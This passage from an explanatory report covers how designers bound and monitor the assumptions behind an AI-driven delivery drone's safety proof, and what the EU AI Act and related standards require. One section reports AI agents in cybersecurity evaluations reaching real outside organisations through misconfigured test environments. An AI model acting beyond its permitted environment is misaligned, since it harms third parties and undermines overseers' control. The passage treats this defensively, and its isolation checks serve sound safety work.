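new end = (n × old end + k) / (n + N).

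The method stores a low and a high value of n. If the new data agree with the interval, the method uses the high value for both ends and the interval narrows. If the observed rate lies outside the interval, which the paper calls a prior-data conflict, the method uses the low value for the end that the data contradict, so that end moves further.

For example, take the designers' original range of 2% to 12% for the miss rate, with a strength between 25 and 200. If the next 50 approaches produce 3 misses, the interval narrows to 2.8% to 10.8%. If they produce 10 misses, it becomes 5.6% to 17.3%, which is higher and also wider. (This applies the rule to misses alone. In the formula as printed, a conflict in any outcome affects all the outcomes, and with only two outcomes the interval would always narrow. Since the paper describes intervals that grow, this looks like a slip.)

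The new upper end is still below 20%, so if the true rate were 20%, a bound computed from it would be too optimistic. Unlike an exact binomial interval, this interval has no stated confidence level. Conflicting data will correct it as they accumulate, but designers shouldn't use it in a proof as if it were already right.

Strength grows with every trial, so a system with a long record would adapt slowly. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap it. Suppose the upper end of an interval is 6% after about 1,000 approaches, and the next 50 produce 10 misses. The upper end rises only to 6.7% with a strength of 1,000, but to 13% with the low strength capped at 50.

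The researchers tested the cap on a chain of 30 states in which one action usually moved the system forward and another usually sent it back to the start. They swapped the two actions' probabilities after a number of runs that ranged from 100 to 100,000. Their method was the only one compared that found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. They left out intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality because, they wrote, the guarantees "lose all meaning" once the distribution changes.

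The experiment made learning easier because the system took its preferred action only 80% of the time and otherwise tried the alternatives, so it could find out that a formerly bad action had become good. A delivery drone can't land on pads that look obstructed to test whether its camera has improved. The method also assumes that the designers already know which transitions are possible. It can correct the probability of a gust, but it can't add a transition they left out, such as the drone tipping over after landing.

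### Inputs unlike the test data

All these methods need a count of errors, which may take weeks to collect. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can react to a single picture. It scores how much the picture differs from the training data, for example by using the neural network's internal values. The designers can set a threshold by scoring 999 familiar pictures that the network did not train on and taking the 990th lowest score. By the reasoning behind conformal prediction, a new familiar picture will score above this threshold at most 1% of the time.

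The 1% is only a false-alarm rate. To learn how often the detector flags snow or a sleeping dog, the designers have to test it on pictures of them, and they cannot do this for objects nobody has thought of. Unfamiliar pictures are also not always the ones the network misreads. It may handle light snow well but miss an ordinary grey box on grey concrete in a picture that gets a low score.

Several flags together are more informative than one. If pictures were independent, 5 or more flags in 100 familiar pictures would occur only about 0.3% of the time. Because they are not independent, the designers should again count approaches instead of pictures.

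### After an alarm

When a check suggests that an assumption is false, the system should first switch to a fallback that does not depend on that assumption. For example, if the camera seems to be missing too many obstructions, asking the operator after each camera alarm will not catch the missed ones, because the camera raises no alarm for them.

Suspending landings until somebody has inspected the camera is safer than asking operators to approve every landing. The operators see the same pictures as the detector, so a scratched lens could mislead them too, and they would get about twenty times as many questions as now. At the worst values in the improved proof, the crash probability with operator approval would be at most 0.32% even with a useless detector, provided that operators wrongly approved no more than 5% of obstructed pads.

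If the same fault affects the whole fleet, the drones should not all divert to one site, and those still in the air need enough battery to reach a clear site. The designers then have to find the cause, collect new data and recompute the bound before landings resume. Raising the threshold after a few inconvenient alarms would make alarms rarer but would not add support for the assumption.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that monitors can also fail, through stale information, wrong thresholds or too many alerts. For safety-critical functions, onboard protection must keep working when a remote monitor fails. If a drone receives no monitoring results for a month, it should not treat that month as free of problems.

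### When a test environment is not closed

Some assumptions are not rates. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the AI company Anthropic said its models had reached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. In August, OpenAI published a report on a July evaluation from which its agents had reached another company, Hugging Face.

These evaluations relied on the assumption that the agents could affect only the test environment. People easily leave this kind of assumption off a list because it describes the laboratory rather than the system under test. If it is false, a test can do real harm, and its results may apply to a different situation from the one the testers intended.

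Checking the assumption that the test environment is closed requires no statistics, because a single outside connection disproves it. Before each run, testers can try to connect to an outside machine they control and confirm that the attempt fails. They can also have the run stop automatically if any traffic leaves the test network. They should repeat the check after every configuration change, because a successful check shows only that the environment was closed at that time.

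### What an assessor should see

An assessor who did not build the system should be able to trace the bound to its evidence. For the drone, this would require five things.

| Item | What the drone's designers should provide |
|---|---|
| List of sources | A drawing of the loop, with the additions found later, such as the diversion site and old pictures, and the date of the last review |
| Form and evidence for each source | For example, an interval for obstructions that ends at 2.5%, from 80 in 4,000 visits, and a limit of 5% on wrong approvals, clearly marked as a judgement |
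| Joint confidence | Just under 95% for the three limits based on counts, and a crash bound of 0.48% that depends on the judgement about operators |
| Fallback | Diversion when no answer comes, with evidence that the other site is clear and within reach |
| Monitors | A signal, threshold and response for each assumption |

The monitors themselves could look like this:

| Assumption | Signal | Alarm | Response |
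|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misses at most 6.6% of obstructions | 50 staged approaches a month | 7 misses | Suspend landings the same day |
| At most 2.5% of approaches meet an obstruction | Camera reports at each pad | 17 in 200 approaches | Inspect the pad before the next landing |
| Operators wrongly approve at most 5% of obstructed pads | 50 test pictures a month, mixed into normal work | 6 wrong approvals | Divert after every camera report |
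| Gusts resemble the simulated ones | Wind readings on board | A gust stronger than any in the simulation | Divert at once and extend the simulation |
| The other site is clear | A fixed camera and a daily inspection | Any obstruction | Stop flights that rely on the site |

The first three alarms go off falsely in about 4% of checks if the true rate is exactly at its limit, and less often if it is lower. This guarantee does not require monitoring the radio link, because the proof holds at any loss rate, but the company would still want to monitor it to keep deliveries running. Each row also needs a named person who can end the suspension, preferably someone who does not lose money while it lasts.

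Documents like these soon stop matching the system they describe. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that regenerates the structured safety argument whenever a formal specification or its verification result changes, which keeps the argument consistent with the proof. The argument will reflect a decline in the camera's performance only if somebody feeds the monitoring results into the tool.

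### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act covers robustness in Article 15 and human oversight in Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces the legal text, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and the article suggests backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists evidence for these requirements, including documented error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions.

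Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being able to stop the system. It sets no limit on how often the people overseeing the system may be wrong. For remote biometric identification, it requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. As with the drone's dark pictures, the second confirmation may add less protection than it seems to.

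Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed regardless of when the technical standards appear. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

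Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that for some products, including those in civil aviation, the Act relies on sector rules instead of applying in full. Articles 14 and 15 therefore do not bind the drone directly. When the EU adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take those articles into account.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting such rules, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026 and that a second will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. A drone that lands without human approval may fit better under the advanced automation that EASA added to its concept paper in June, which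 includes operations where the human user is remote or absent. As of late 2026, EASA has not set a final figure for the drone's designers to meet.

Two voluntary standards come closer to the method described here. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard that helps analysts find triggering conditions, calls for manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, derive validation targets from them, and keep looking for new hazards in service. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. It also calls for safety performance indicators (measurements with thresholds tied to claims in the argument), such as a monthly limit on missed boxes.

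| Source | Numbers it requires | What the developer must justify |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Declared accuracy, with no general minimum | Why accuracy and robustness are appropriate |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Two people for remote biometric identification | Why oversight is effective |
| ISO 21448 | Criteria and targets that the manufacturer sets | Why they are strict enough and the evidence meets them |
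| UL 4600 | Thresholds for the manufacturer's own indicators | The whole safety case |

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. A single minimum accuracy for all systems would make little sense, because the error rate that is tolerable in a recruitment program has no bearing on what is tolerable in a drone. But without a minimum, much depends on which figure the provider chooses to declare. A system can have high accuracy and still have a high miss rate, so an assessor should ask for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, each with its uncertainty interval and the test conditions.

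The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The 2026 regulation dropped the plan for a mandatory template, and the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. Providers have more freedom to design a monitor that suits their product, but they must justify its thresholds themselves. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must still ensure the people overseeing those systems are competent.
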